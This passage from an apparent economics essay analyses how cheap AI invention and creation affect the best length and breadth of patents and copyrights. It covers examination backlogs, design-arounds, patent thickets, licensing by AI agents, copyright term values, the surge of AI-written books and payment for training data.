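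A modest increase in applications can overwhelm a patent office. If an office can examine 500,000 applications a year and receives 600,000, the queue grows by 100,000 a year. After five years, a new applicant waits an extra year. During that year, competitors don't know what they may sell, and the applicant loses part of the patent's term, which runs from filing. If examiners hurry instead, they will grant more patents on obvious inventions, which stay in force until someone pays to challenge them.

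Perritt found that Claude could analyze obviousness almost as well as an examiner, which suggests that a patent office using AI could handle many more applications with the same staff. But applicants can run the same analysis before they file and rewrite their claims until the model no longer flags them as obvious.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues warned in 2023 of "potentially unlimited inventions", more concentrated ownership, and more overlapping patents that could obstruct later products. Abbott would make applicants report AI's role in their inventions so that examiners can see where AI has become the normal way to invent. But this would give applicants another reason to hide that role, since reporting it could make their own inventions look obvious.

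Cheap applications are especially attractive for ideas that nobody can use yet. Abramowicz and Duffy give the example of a 1998 patent application for software that shows a small preview of a document, when most computers may have been too slow for it. Somebody who files hundreds of such applications can wait for others to make one of the ideas practical and then demand payment. Under their approach, most of these patents would fail because they don't bring a usable product to market any sooner.

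Companies can also publish ideas to stop others from patenting them, because anything public before an application's filing date counts as prior art. With AI, a company could publish millions of variations on a rival's product at little cost. Since the skilled person is presumed to know all the prior art, these variations could count against a later application even if nobody had read them.

This tactic has limits. Gierse and colleagues explain that what a model could have written doesn't count as prior art unless someone made it public. Even then, it may not count if a skilled reader couldn't make the invention work from the description, and AI models sometimes produce plausible text that is wrong. Examiners would also have to search this material and decide which parts were usable, which would add to the queue.

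Publishing an invention to block patents on it helps the public when the invention would have arrived soon anyway, because everyone can use it from the start, but it could do serious harm in the case of a drug. If someone had published a list of all the candidate molecules from the antibiotic project described earlier, with workable recipes, before the researchers filed for a patent, nobody could have patented the successful one as a new compound. A company could still have sought a patent on using it to treat infections, but competitors can often get around such patents more easily. Publishing the list would have cost almost nothing, yet it would have kept the antibiotic from patients if a company couldn't recover the cost of clinical trials with this weaker protection.

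## Copying, designing around and building on earlier inventions

How easily competitors can get around a patent depends on its breadth, meaning how different a rival or follow-on product must be to fall outside it. A narrow patent on the water filter might cover one design of self-cleaning valve, so a rival could sell the same filter with another valve. A broad patent might cover every filter that cleans itself. Breadth matters to copiers, who want to sell something that does the same job, and to improvers, who want to sell something better, and AI can help both groups.

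### Long and narrow, or short and broad

A government can give an inventor the same total profit through many years of weak protection or a few years of strong protection. Gilbert and Shapiro (1990), in *Optimal Patent Length and Breadth*, showed that, under certain conditions, the best patent never expires and is only broad enough to pay for the research. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, explain that this model measures breadth by the price the owner can charge. A narrower patent allows closer substitutes, which push the price down.

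The filter from the earlier example shows why a long, narrow patent can be better. It cost $2 million to create, each unit costs $10 to make, and its owner wants to charge $60.

| Price the patent allows | Yearly profit | Years needed to recover $2 million | Deadweight loss over those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $250,000 | 8 | $800,000 |
| $50 | $240,000 | 8.3 | $500,000 |
| $40 | $210,000 | 9.5 | $286,000 |
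| $30 | $160,000 | 12.5 | $125,000 |
| $20 | $90,000 | 22.2 | $0 |

Cutting the price from $60 to $50 costs the owner only $10,000 a year, because another 1,000 households buy a filter, and reduces the deadweight loss by $40,000 a year. The public loses much less when the inventor receives the same $2 million more slowly.

This works only if people keep buying the filter long enough. If AI produced a better filter after ten years, the owner would never recover its costs at $30.

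Narrow patents also cause a loss that the table leaves out. If rivals may sell a filter with a clumsier valve, some households will buy it to save money, although the better valve costs no more to make. A broader patent would keep the clumsy filter off the market, but the owner could then charge more, and some households would go without any filter. The economist Paul Klemperer analyzed this choice in 1990, and Riis and Shi (2012), in *Sequential Innovation and Optimal Patent Design*, note that the best patent in his model can be finite or endless. Short, broad patents do better when high prices mostly push buyers toward inferior versions, and long, narrow ones do better when they mostly make buyers give up on the product.

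### When rivals can design around a patent

Rivals in both models can produce their substitutes at no cost. *Patent Policy and Costly Imitation* (Gallini, 1992) adds that cost and finds that a longer patent makes rivals more likely to "invent around" it. The best patent in this model is short enough to discourage them from doing so.

Suppose a rival would have to spend $600,000 to design its own version of the filter, and the two companies would then earn $60,000 a year each. The rival would need ten years of sales to recover its money. If the patent lasts ten years or less, the rival will wait and copy the filter for free when it expires, so an eight-year patent earns the owner its $2 million. Under a 20-year patent, rivals would keep entering until each could only just recover its $600,000. The owner would sell at the same price as they do, so it too would earn about $600,000, less than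 under the eight-year patent.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of designing around the patent by 90%, to $60,000. Any patent longer than a year would then attract rivals, and one year of sales earns only $250,000. That is less than the $380,000 it costs to create the filter even when AI has made the idea cheap. Changing the patent's term cannot solve this, so the government would have to make the patent broader. But if AI also cut the total cost of creating the filter by 90%, to $200,000, a one-year patent of the original breadth would be enough. Whether the patent needs to be broader therefore depends on whether AI cuts the cost of designing around it by more than the cost of creating the filter.

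Gallini assumes that the patent owner does nothing while rivals take its customers. Maurer and Scotchmer pointed out in 1998 that the owner could instead license the patent to those rivals, on terms that make designing around it pointless. Nobody then wastes money on imitation, and the argument for long, narrow patents holds again.

*Optimal Patent Policy for Pharmaceutical Industry* (Izhak, Saxell and Takalo, 2020) tested Gallini's theory on American drugs. A generic drug company can enter the market early if it shows that a drug's patent is invalid or doesn't cover its own version. The paper studied two legal changes that affected patents examined for more than three years but hardly affected others. The first shortened the effective terms of those patents by 17%, and the rate of successful early entry fell by 8–10 percentage points. The second lengthened them by 10%, and early entry rose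 by seven points. On average, an extra year of patent term raised early entry by about five points.

Broader patents seemed to reduce early entry by about two points. Izhak and colleagues based that estimate on differences in how generous patent examiners are, and they call it inconclusive because patent offices don't assign examiners entirely at random. They conclude that drug patents should probably be shorter and broader.

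In their model, a longer patent can also discourage new drugs because it attracts more challenges. If the cost of a challenge rises with the square of its chance of success, a longer term encourages drug development only until challenges succeed half the time. Beyond that point, the extra challenges cost the owner more than the extra years are worth. If AI made challenges cheaper, for example by finding old publications that undermine a patent, the model would reach that point at a shorter term.

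These results apply less to AI systems that design new molecules. A company with a new molecule has to run its own clinical trials, while a generic company can rely on the original company's trials because it sells the same drug.

### Super-fast followers in the drug industry

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, and drug companies file before clinical trials begin. A competitor can therefore read about a promising molecule years before it goes on sale, and AI could help it find a different molecule that acts on the same target. In October, Quinn warned in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* (2026) that AI might weaken the economic basis of drug discovery even as it helped to find new medicines. In a November follow-up, *AI and Drug Patents* (2026), Quinn described "super-fast followers" that could quickly analyze published inventions and seek patents on related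 ones. The protein experiments described earlier support part of this argument, because changing an existing protein worked far more often than designing a new one.

Followers could make an invention unprofitable without taking many of its sales. The drug in the earlier example earns 500 over ten years and costs 410 after AI has made it cheaper to invent. If a follower took half the sales in the last three of those years, the first company would earn 425. If the follower arrived a year earlier, the first company would earn 400, and the drug would no longer be worth developing.

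However, a follower saves much less than a generic company does. INET's *Rethinking Pharmaceutical Innovation Policy* argues that the industry's economics depend on clinical evidence, not knowledge of the compound, and a follower has to pay for its own clinical evidence.

A company developing a second drug for the same target has to choose when to start. If it starts as soon as the first company's patent application appears, nobody has yet shown that the target works in patients, so it takes much the same risk as the first company. If it waits for the first company's trial results, it avoids most of that risk but may arrive years later. A second drug benefits patients, since competition can lower prices and some people respond better to one drug than to another.

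Companies are already trying to mislead competitors who follow their work. Fierce Biotech quotes an adviser who tells biotech companies to patent variations on their main idea, and sometimes to file a cheap application on a drug they plan to abandon. AI could produce both kinds of filing in bulk.

Companies could also claim more in each patent, but American law limits this. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected claims to every antibody that attached to and blocked a certain protein. Amgen had described 26 such antibodies and left others to find the rest by trial and error. AI might help a company describe and make thousands of working versions, which could justify a broader claim.

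Publishing less would slow followers, but it would also hurt others who learn from patents. Bertolotti (2022), an earlier version of the study of the 1995 change in patent terms, found that when inventors disclosed less new knowledge, others in the same field produced less afterwards. AI may reduce the quality of disclosure without anyone intending it. *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?* warns that AI-written applications will make existing disclosure problems worse.

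### Paying the first inventor without stopping the second

Improvers create a different problem from copiers because the public wants the improvement as well as the original. Suzanne Scotchmer explained in 1991 that the first inventor should receive some of the profit from later inventions that depend on the original. Otherwise, an inventor might never make something whose main value lies in what others do with it. But every dollar that goes to the first inventor reduces the second inventor's reason to invest.

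Suppose a laboratory tool costs 100 to create and earns 40 by itself. Another company could spend 80 on an application of the tool that would earn 150. Together the tool and the application would earn 190 and cost 180, so both are worth making. The tool's patent covers the application, so the second company needs a license to sell it.

If the companies bargain after the second has spent its 80, they will ignore that cost because the money is gone. An even split of the 150 gives the second company 75, which is 5 less than it spent. The second company expects this loss, so it never starts. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Getting its own patent wouldn't help the second company, because an improvement can be patentable and still infringe an earlier patent, in which case its inventor can't sell it without a license (Riis, 2017, *Patent Design*).

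Jerry Green and Scotchmer showed in 1995 that an agreement made before the second company invests can solve this part of the problem. The companies would split the 70 left after the application's cost, getting 35 each, so the second company would go ahead. But the first would receive only 75 in total for a tool that costs 100 to create, so it wouldn't create it. They concluded that patents have to last longer when different companies make the successive inventions than when one company makes them all.

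AI changes the result, and the direction depends on whose costs it reduces. The table shows each company's profit or loss in three situations.

| Cost of the tool and the application | First company, if its patent doesn't cover the application | First company, with a license agreed beforehand | Second company, if they bargain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 80 (before AI) | −60 | −25 | −5 |
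| 100 and 8 | −60 | 11 | 67 |
| 10 and 80 | 30 | 65 | −5 |
| 10 and 8 | 30 | 101 | 67 |

If AI cuts the cost of the application to 8, a license agreed beforehand leaves the first company 11 ahead. Late bargaining also stops being a problem, because the second company has so little to lose. The first company still needs a patent broad enough to cover the application, because the tool by itself loses 60.

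If AI instead cuts the cost of the tool to 10, the first company makes a profit without any claim on the application. A broad patent then does only harm, because it exposes the second company to hold-up, but the first company would still want one. Gallini and Scotchmer cite work by Vincenzo Denicolò showing that shifting profit toward early inventors may encourage a wasteful race at the first stage and too little investment at the second. In the last row of the table, the winner of such a race would receive 111 for a tool that costs 10, which is enough to attract eleven companies.

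Patents should therefore give less protection against later improvers where AI makes the first invention cheap to develop. Broad protection is worth keeping where the first invention remains expensive and AI makes only its applications cheap.

A first inventor may also refuse to license. James Watt would not license improvements to his steam engine, and many appeared when his patents expired in 1800. Edmund Kitch argued in 1977 that broad patents encourage development of an invention, but that depends on the owners' willingness to license.

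### Effective life and overlapping patents

A patent stops earning money before it expires if a better product that it doesn't cover takes its buyers. The time until that happens, the patent's effective life, is central to Ted O'Donoghue, Scotchmer and Jacques-François Thisse's 1998 model of products that repeatedly replace one another.

The length of a patent hardly matters in an industry where AI replaces products every two years or so. Suppose a better product is equally likely to appear at any moment and takes two years to appear on average. A 20-year patent then provides an average of about 2 years of protected sales, a 10-year patent 1.99 years and a 5-year patent 1.84 years. Cutting the term from 20 years to five would reduce the average owner's protected sales by only about 8%. Buyers would also gain little, except on the one product in twelve that nobody had improved on after five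 years.

Patent breadth matters far more when inventions build on earlier ones. If a patent also covers improvements, its owner can collect royalties on each new version until the patent expires. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that short patents with this breadth can reward inventors more efficiently than long, narrow ones, because less of the profit goes to very valuable products that companies would have made anyway and more goes to products they might not have made otherwise. Riis and Shi add that the better an invention is, the shorter and broader its patent should be. People who already have a good product lose less by waiting for a large improvement instead of a small one.

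But protection against improvers can be so broad that it slows invention. Chor and Lai (2014) found that innovation is fastest when breadth is limited, and that even narrower protection is best for the public. Meller (2022), in *Patent Length and Breadth as Policy Instruments*, reviewed ten years of such models. The best protection was as narrow as possible in some models, as broad as possible in others, and somewhere in between in the rest.

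Broad patents also pile up when products change quickly. Suppose each patent has 18 years left when its product goes on sale, and an improvement arrives every two years. If each patent covers all later versions, every new product falls under nine patents, its own and eight earlier ones.

If the owners set their royalties separately, the total can be much higher than any of them would want. Suppose the product costs nothing to make, its price is the sum of the royalties, *P*, and it sells *1 − P* units. Each owner sets the royalty that earns it the most, given what the others charge. With *n* owners, each royalty is 1/(n + 1), so the total price is

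*P = n / (n + 1)*

A single owner charges 0.5 and sells 0.5 units, while nine owners charge a combined 0.9 and sell only 0.1 units, because each raises its royalty without counting the sales that the other eight lose. The nine owners earn 0.09 in total, less than the 0.25 they could have earned by agreeing on a joint price of 0.5.

Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg argued in 1998 that licensing would probably fail in biomedical research, where researchers had to negotiate several licenses. AI could increase the number of licenses they need. The legal scholar Arti Rai worries that patent offices will grant patents on speculative AI-generated ideas without enough scrutiny, which could deter others from pursuing those ideas (Duke Law, 2025). A field crowded with patents can also change what companies work on. Foley & Lardner's *Patent analysis is increasingly shaping AI-driven target and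 drug candidate selection* says that teams choosing between two drug targets may prefer the one that is easier to patent, even if the early evidence for the other is stronger.

Gupta (2024) notes that several patents of uncertain scope often cover the same drug, which makes its period of monopoly more flexible than the fixed term of a single patent. Shortening the term of each patent may therefore have less effect than expected if the owner can keep adding new patents on the same product.

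### When copying helps the inventor

Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, argue that inventors can be better off when others are free to copy them. This can happen when each invention builds on the last and competitors take different approaches to finding the next one.

A much simpler example than their model shows the mechanism. Suppose each generation of a product earns 10, and a company has a 60% chance of finding the next one. If nobody finds it, the product line ends. A company that uses its patent to exclude rivals can expect to earn 25 in total, which is 10 divided by the 40% chance that the line ends at each step. If a rival instead searches independently, and each company may copy what the other finds, the chance that both fail is only 16%. Each company gets 5 per generation, but the line lasts so much longer that each can expect to earn about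 31.

This ignores the cost of research and assumes that competition doesn't reduce the combined profit, though it usually does. The result also depends on the rival trying something different. If both companies use the same AI model and it leads them to the same ideas, they will succeed or fail together. The chance of failure then stays at 40%, and each company can expect only 12.5, half of what it could expect if it excluded its rival.

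Bessen and Maskin say their model appears to explain a natural experiment in the software industry, where companies had invented a great deal before patents became widely available. AI has made software cheap to improve. Their argument could become stronger if software companies use a variety of AI models and data, and weaker if most rely on the same few.

### Evidence from genes, mice and court decisions

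Four studies measured how exclusive rights affected later research. One, by Heidi Williams, examined genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera sold access to its data and restricted by contract how buyers could use it. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, within about two years. Williams compared roughly 1,700 of Celera's genes with genes that had been public from the start. Celera's genes led to 20–30% less research and product development, and the gap lasted long after the restrictions ended.

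Bhaven Sampat and Williams later compared human genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some examiners approve more applications than others, so approval depends partly on luck. Neither comparison showed that patents had an important effect on later research, on average. One possible reason these results differ from those for Celera is that Celera restricted access to the gene sequences, while patents make them public.

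Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman studied patents whose validity the Federal Circuit reviewed. A computer assigns judges to cases there, and some judges invalidate patents more often than others. Invalidating a patent led to about 50% more citations to it by other inventors, a rough measure of how much they built on it. The increase was concentrated in computers, electronics and medical instruments, and came mainly from small companies building on large companies' patents. Galasso and Schankerman found no such effect for drugs or chemicals. But few patents reach an appeals court, and those that do are unusually valuable.

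The fourth study, by Fiona Murray and her coauthors, examines research using genetically engineered mice. *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* (Merges and Nelson, 1990) describes a 1988 patent on one such mouse, in which the patent office allowed a claim to any "non-human mammal" made by the same method. DuPont controlled the rights to that mouse and to another engineering method, and its terms restricted how academics could use and share the animals. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to give academic researchers easier access. Murray and her coauthors compared later research using these mice with research using mice the agreements didn't affect. Research using the mice covered by the agreements increased, more of it came from researchers and institutions new to the field, and it covered a wider range of topics.

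Together, the studies suggest that patents alone don't always hold back later inventors. Restricting access to data or materials seems more harmful, as do large companies' patents in fields where products combine many inventions. For AI-made inventions, this points toward narrower patents in software and electronics, with less reason to narrow them for drugs. It also suggests that replacing patents with secrecy could hurt later inventors more than keeping the patents would.

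The size of these effects may differ when AI does the follow-on research. All four studies cover periods when people did that research, and each person could pursue only a few ideas. If AI can test hundreds of improvements in a month, a two-year restriction could block many more improvements than Celera's did. Such a restriction would also encourage researchers to look for ways around it.

There is still little direct evidence on AI-made inventions. Freilich and Rai (2026), in *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs*, report that these patents show signs of scientific progress but also raise new legal problems. The patents are hard to find because a patent on a compound doesn't have to disclose how the compound was discovered. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) explains that an earlier study in *Science* started with companies that market themselves as exclusively AI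 drug developers. That approach misses drug companies that use AI alongside other methods, so it can't show how AI affects patents across the industry.

### Whether AI agents could make licensing cheaper

Most of the problems with improvers would shrink if companies could easily license patents to each other. AI agents could search for relevant patents, estimate their value and negotiate terms. Suppose an improvement would earn a profit of 10 before licensing costs, but its inventor needs nine licenses that cost 2 each to negotiate. The inventor would drop the project because the negotiations would cost 18. If agents cut the cost of each negotiation to 0.2, the total would be 1.8 and the project could go ahead, provided the royalties left enough profit.

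Cheap negotiation would also make it easier to agree before anyone invests, which removes the hold-up problem. Like anyone selling a secret idea, the second inventor would still risk the other side using it without paying. Human negotiators can't forget an idea they have heard, but two AI agents could in principle assess it in a secure system that erases it if no deal follows.

But agents wouldn't stop nine owners from charging too much. If each agent set the best royalty for its own client, the total price would still be 0.9, no matter how quickly the agents worked. To lower it, the owners would have to agree on one price for all nine patents. A joint price is lower for buyers when a product needs every patent, but higher when any one of them would be enough, because it ends competition between the owners. Competition authorities would have to tell these cases apart, which could be difficult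 if the agents negotiate thousands of licenses a day.

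## How long copyright should last when works are cheap to make

A writer can usually compete with an earlier book without a license, because copyright leaves the book's ideas free for others to use. Unlike a patent, copyright also allows independent creation. If two poets who have never read each other write the same verse, each owns a copyright in it.

That makes copyright a weaker monopoly than a patent, since a reader who finds one thriller too expensive can buy a similar one. But copyright lasts much longer, and it gives the owner control of translations, sequels and films based on the work. If an American novelist publishes a book at 40 and dies at 80, the copyright runs for 110 years. A patent filed on the day of publication would expire after 20 years.

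### What the later years are worth

Those later years do little to encourage writing, because money that arrives in the distant future is worth very little today. At an interest rate of 7%, a dollar paid a year from now is worth about 93 cents, and a dollar paid in 80 years is worth less than half a cent. If a work earns the same amount every year, the first *t* years of protection carry this share of the value of a right that never expires:

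*share = 1 − 1/1.07<sup>t</sup>*

Most works also lose their audience over time, which makes the early years count for more.

| Years of protection | Share of a perpetual right's value, steady revenue | Share if revenue falls 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 45% |
| 14 | 61% | 81% |
| 28 | 85% | 96% |
| 50 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The first American copyright law, passed in 1790, gave authors 14 years, plus another 14 if they were still alive. If a work earns steady revenue, those 28 years account for 85% of the value of a perpetual copyright, and all the years after the 100th account for about 0.1%.

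Suppose a novel costs as much to write as a perpetual copyright would earn, so the author breaks even only if protection never ends. If AI cuts that cost to a tenth, about a year and a half of protection repays it. But revenue will probably fall if AI makes everyone else's novels cheaper too. If the book loses half its sales to competitors, its cost is a fifth of what a perpetual copyright would earn, and repaying it takes a little over three years.

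### How long economists thought copyright should last

In 1998 Congress added 20 years to American copyrights, including those on works that already existed. Seventeen economists supported a challenge to the law in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*. Their brief, *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002), considers an author who lives for 30 years after writing a book. The law extended that book's copyright from 80 years to 100. With steady revenue and a 7% discount rate, the extra years add 0.33% to the present value of the author's royalties. Making the copyright perpetual would add only another 0.12%.

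Extending copyright on existing works couldn't encourage anyone to create them, so the brief treats the extension as a windfall. Liebowitz and Margolis (2005), in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, summarize the objection this way: the extra revenue comes so late that authors heavily discount it, while the monopoly losses on old works begin at once.

The brief is less decisive about new works, because the harm from a longer term also lies decades away, and Akerlof and colleagues accept that it is small in today's money. The 0.33% figure also depends on the interest rate. At a rate of 3%, the extra 20 years would add about 4.6%. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003.

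The brief also argued that long copyrights make it harder to build on old works, because a new creator has to find the owners and negotiate with them. This is a bigger problem when works are cheap to make. If finding the owner of a forgotten novel costs $500, that adds 5% to the cost of a $10,000 translation, but it is ten times the cost of a $50 AI translation.

*Forever Minus a Day?* (Pollock, 2008) estimates from data on books and recordings that the best copyright term is about 15 years. The calculation involves the same trade-off as the one for patents. Pollock's slides, *How Long Should Copyright Last?*, show how much the answer depends on the inputs, which include cultural decay, the rate at which works lose their appeal each year.

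| Cultural decay | Interest rate | Deadweight loss, as a share of a work's value to the public | Best term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 5% | 51.8 years |
| 3.5% | 5% | 7% | 30.7 years |
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 18.5 years |
| 6.5% | 7% | 15% | 10.6 years |
| 8% | 8% | 20% | 6.5 years |

Pollock considered the combinations near the top unlikely and put the upper end of a 99% interval at 38 years. The slides also assume that an additional work is worth only 12% as much to the public as an average one. If additional works produced by AI were as good as existing ones, the best term would be longer.

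In an earlier version of the paper, Pollock (2007) proved that the best level of copyright falls as production gets cheaper. With the open-ended pool of inventions described earlier, however, cheaper invention did not change the best patent term. Copyright may be different because people have limited time to read and listen, so each additional novel adds less once there are millions.

No single copyright term will suit every kind of work. CREATe, a British center for copyright research, points out that a film costing millions needs more incentive than a home video, and that some creators can recover their costs through advertising or a paywall.

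In *Indefinitely Renewable Copyright* (2003), Landes and Posner considered letting owners renew copyright for a fee as many times as they liked. The owner of an old film would have a reason to restore it, and a public register would make owners easy to find. Most works would still lose protection early. Owners renewed fewer than 11% of the American copyrights registered between 1883 and 1964, although the fee was small. Of 10,027 books published in the United States in 1930, only 174 were still in print in 2001.

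There are good objections to endless renewal. The works worth renewing are the ones most people would like to use freely. Akerlof and colleagues had already noted that trademarks protect investment in a brand and that a new translation gets its own copyright. Landes and Posner calculate that, at a 10% interest rate, 25 years of protection provides more than 90% of the value of a perpetual right. Endless renewal is therefore mainly a way to look after old works and would do little to encourage new ones. Landes and Posner also found that even small fee increases discourage many owners from renewing, so the fees could be more useful than the renewals if AI produces a very large number of works.

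### Whether protection changes what people make

All these calculations assume that people create more when they expect to earn more. Giorcelli and Moser tested this on Italian opera in the Napoleonic period, when some Italian states had copyright laws and others did not. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) cites their study as evidence that copyright encourages creativity by increasing authors' pay. It also cites studies in which copyright reduced access to books and discouraged people from reusing protected material in new works.

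The opera results are a poor guide to works that a machine can produce in minutes, because an opera took a composer weeks or months of skilled work. For machine-made works, the natural experiment is the American refusal to protect purely AI-made art. Yang and Zhang report that Li, Cheah and Kim (2025) studied prices on large freelancing sites after a US district court ruled that such art had no copyright, and found that prices for AI art projects fell by about 32%.

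If the ruling caused the whole drop, roughly a third of what buyers had paid was for the power to stop others from copying the picture, and the rest was for the picture itself. But image generators were improving quickly in those years, which could have lowered prices without any ruling. A lower price also doesn't necessarily mean fewer pictures. Someone who makes an image in ten minutes may keep selling at two-thirds of the old price, while an illustrator who needs a week might give up.

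### More books than readers have time for

Books provide better evidence on quantity. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), Amazon released about 100,000 new e-books a month in 2020–22 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. The summary describes research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who estimated each book's readership from its number of reader ratings.

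Reimers and Waldfogel also ran AI-detection software on more than 50,000 randomly chosen titles. According to results quoted in Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026), the software found AI use in almost no books through 2022, then in 30% of new books in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. Readers used these books much less than other new books and rated them lower, though the gap in use narrowed considerably between 2023 and 2025. The latest version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), attributes most of the gap to the kind of author who uses AI, since authors whose earlier books sold poorly were more likely to adopt it.

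Stronger copyright didn't cause this growth. The United States offered no protection for purely AI-written text, and few of the new authors seem to have sought any. An early version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), notes that annual American copyright registrations for literary works rose only from 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024. Copyright doesn't require registration, and many authors could claim the parts they wrote themselves, so this doesn't prove they would have published without any protection. It does suggest that lower costs were enough to bring in a very large number of books.

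Whether readers benefit depends on where the new books rank. In each category and month, the 100 most popular new books were no better than before, but the next thousand were better. With three times as many books, the 200th-best book can be better than before even as average quality falls.

NBER reports that if the number of books had stayed the same while average quality fell, readers' total benefit would have dropped by 13%. Because the number of books increased, readers instead gained about 5%, or about 10% at the peak rate of publishing. The January version estimated a gain of a quarter to a half, while in the latest version AI books helped readers "only modestly". The estimates clearly depend on the model, but in the later ones, tripling the number of books increased the benefit by far less than a factor of three.

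A small example with made-up numbers shows why. Reimers and Waldfogel use a more detailed version of the same kind of model. Each book has a weight that represents its appeal, and a reader picks it with probability

*weight / (1 + total weight of all books)*

The benefit to readers is proportional to the logarithm of 1 plus the total weight of the books, where the 1 stands for reading nothing. If the existing books have a total weight of 9, then 90% of people choose one of them. Suppose AI triples the number of books, but each new one is a tenth as appealing as the average old one, so the new books add 1.8 to the total weight. About 15% of people then choose a new book, but the share who read anything rises only from 90% to 91.5%, because nine out of ten of the new books' readers would otherwise have read an older book. The existing books lose 15% of their audience, and the benefit to readers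 rises by 7%.

Drawing readers away from other authors is wasteful when a book takes a year to write, and much less so when it takes an afternoon. But the authors who lose readers may still spend as long on each book as they used to. Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign by 2025 that these authors were giving up writing. Authors active before AI arrived released more books than before, and their output of books written without AI held steady.

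Images may be different. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image market and found that AI images crowded out the production of other images, though the quality and variety of the images people bought improved. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Goldberg as saying that sellers who weren't very competitive before AI are "being squeezed out". A buyer who needs a picture of a sunset will probably accept any good one, while many readers want the next book by a particular author.

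The benefit could grow if AI starts producing hits. De Rassenfosse and colleagues explain that cheaper creation has helped the public most when nobody could predict which works would succeed, because more attempts then bring more hits as well as more failures. If AI works are predictably mediocre, the gain is small. The unchanged top 100 is consistent with predictable mediocrity, but those data end in 2025, and AI books were already catching up.

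A longer copyright would do almost nothing for human authors who lose readers to AI, because protection for 70 years or more already provides over 99% of the value of a perpetual right. A shorter term might not hurt them much either. If a novel costs half as much to produce as it would earn under a perpetual right, its author needs about 10 years of protection to break even. If the novel loses 15% of its readers, the author needs about 13 years, which is still within Pollock's 15. Paying these authors for the use of their books in training AI could make more difference to them than any change in the term.

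### Three ways to treat AI output

The simplest option is to give purely AI-made works no copyright, as American law does. Elmahjub (2025) argues in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* that works should be free for all unless someone can show that protecting them benefits the public. Protecting everything AI produces would take an enormous amount of material out of free use. Independent creation would still be legal, but it might become hard to prove. A songwriter accused of copying one of millions of AI-written songs online couldn't easily show that they, or the AI tool they used, had never come across it.

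De Rassenfosse and colleagues think a complete ban on protection is very unlikely to be best. Turning an AI-written script into a film may cost a lot, and if the script has no copyright, a rival can film it too. The first studio would still own what its director and crew contributed. That protection shrinks as AI takes over more of the filming, but so does the cost the studio has to recover.

Full copyright would solve the studio's problem but create large windfalls in other cases. Britain's 50-year term for computer-generated works is worth 97% as much as a perpetual right, even for a picture that cost a few cents to make.

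A short registered right would fall between the two. Suppose the owner of an AI-made work could pay $50 for five years of protection. Those years are worth 29% as much as a perpetual right, enough to repay the cost of any work made for less than that amount. A publisher with a promising book would pay the fee. Someone who uploads 500 books and expects to earn $20 from each would not, and those books would be free to use from the start.

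Yang and Zhang's model gives some support to partial protection for AI works. In the model, the most skilled people create works themselves, the less skilled use AI, and the least skilled create nothing. Some copyright for AI works raises total welfare, but a government that cared only about consumers would choose the lowest level available. When AI developers need new human works for training, strong protection for AI works can backfire because it leads some people who would have written those human works to use AI instead.

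In the model, everyone can tell AI works from human ones. But in practice, someone could avoid the fee and the short term by claiming to have written an AI-generated book, since copyright in human works arises automatically and no examiner checks who wrote them. Lawmakers couldn't easily close that gap by requiring everyone to register, because the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, bars countries from making foreign authors register. It also sets a minimum term of the author's life plus 50 years for most works. Elmahjub argues that the treaty presupposes human authors, which may leave countries free to set different rules for AI output.

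Owners would be less tempted to lie than the difference between five years and a century suggests. If a book's revenue falls by 30% a year, five years of protection is worth 88% as much as a perpetual right. Its owner would gain little from the longer term and might lie only to save the $50. Owners whose works keep selling for decades would gain the most from lying, but they would also be the most likely to be sued over who wrote those works.

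## Paying for the human works that AI learns from

Authors who lose readers to AI-written books may have written some of the material that the AI systems were trained on. Paying for training material can encourage new works only if people expect the payment before they create them. Paying for existing books gives their owners a windfall, as extending the copyright on old books did.

New human works matter to AI developers for several reasons. A model trained only on old text has no information about last week's trial, and someone has to attend the trial before any model can summarize it. New works also reflect changes in language and taste. Finally, Yang and Zhang cite experiments in which models got worse after training on AI output.

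Human works matter less for training where AI can check its own output. A model can write a million programs, run them and learn from the ones that work, but no such test exists for novels. AI systems that gathered facts through their own experiments and interviews would need fewer human reports. Once new human works added nothing to what a model could already produce, they would no longer matter for training. Readers might still want these works, but could pay for them directly.

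### What American courts had decided by late 2026

American courts handle these disputes under fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup found that training on books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the company will pay about $3,000 per book. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. The payment settles a dispute about piracy, so it is weak evidence of what a training license is worth. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys its books doesn't need such a license.

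In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a different judge ruled for Meta even though it had also used pirated books. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues point out in *Market Design for AI* (2026) that the judge tied the ruling to the evidence in that case and suggested that the writers suing Meta could have won with a better record.

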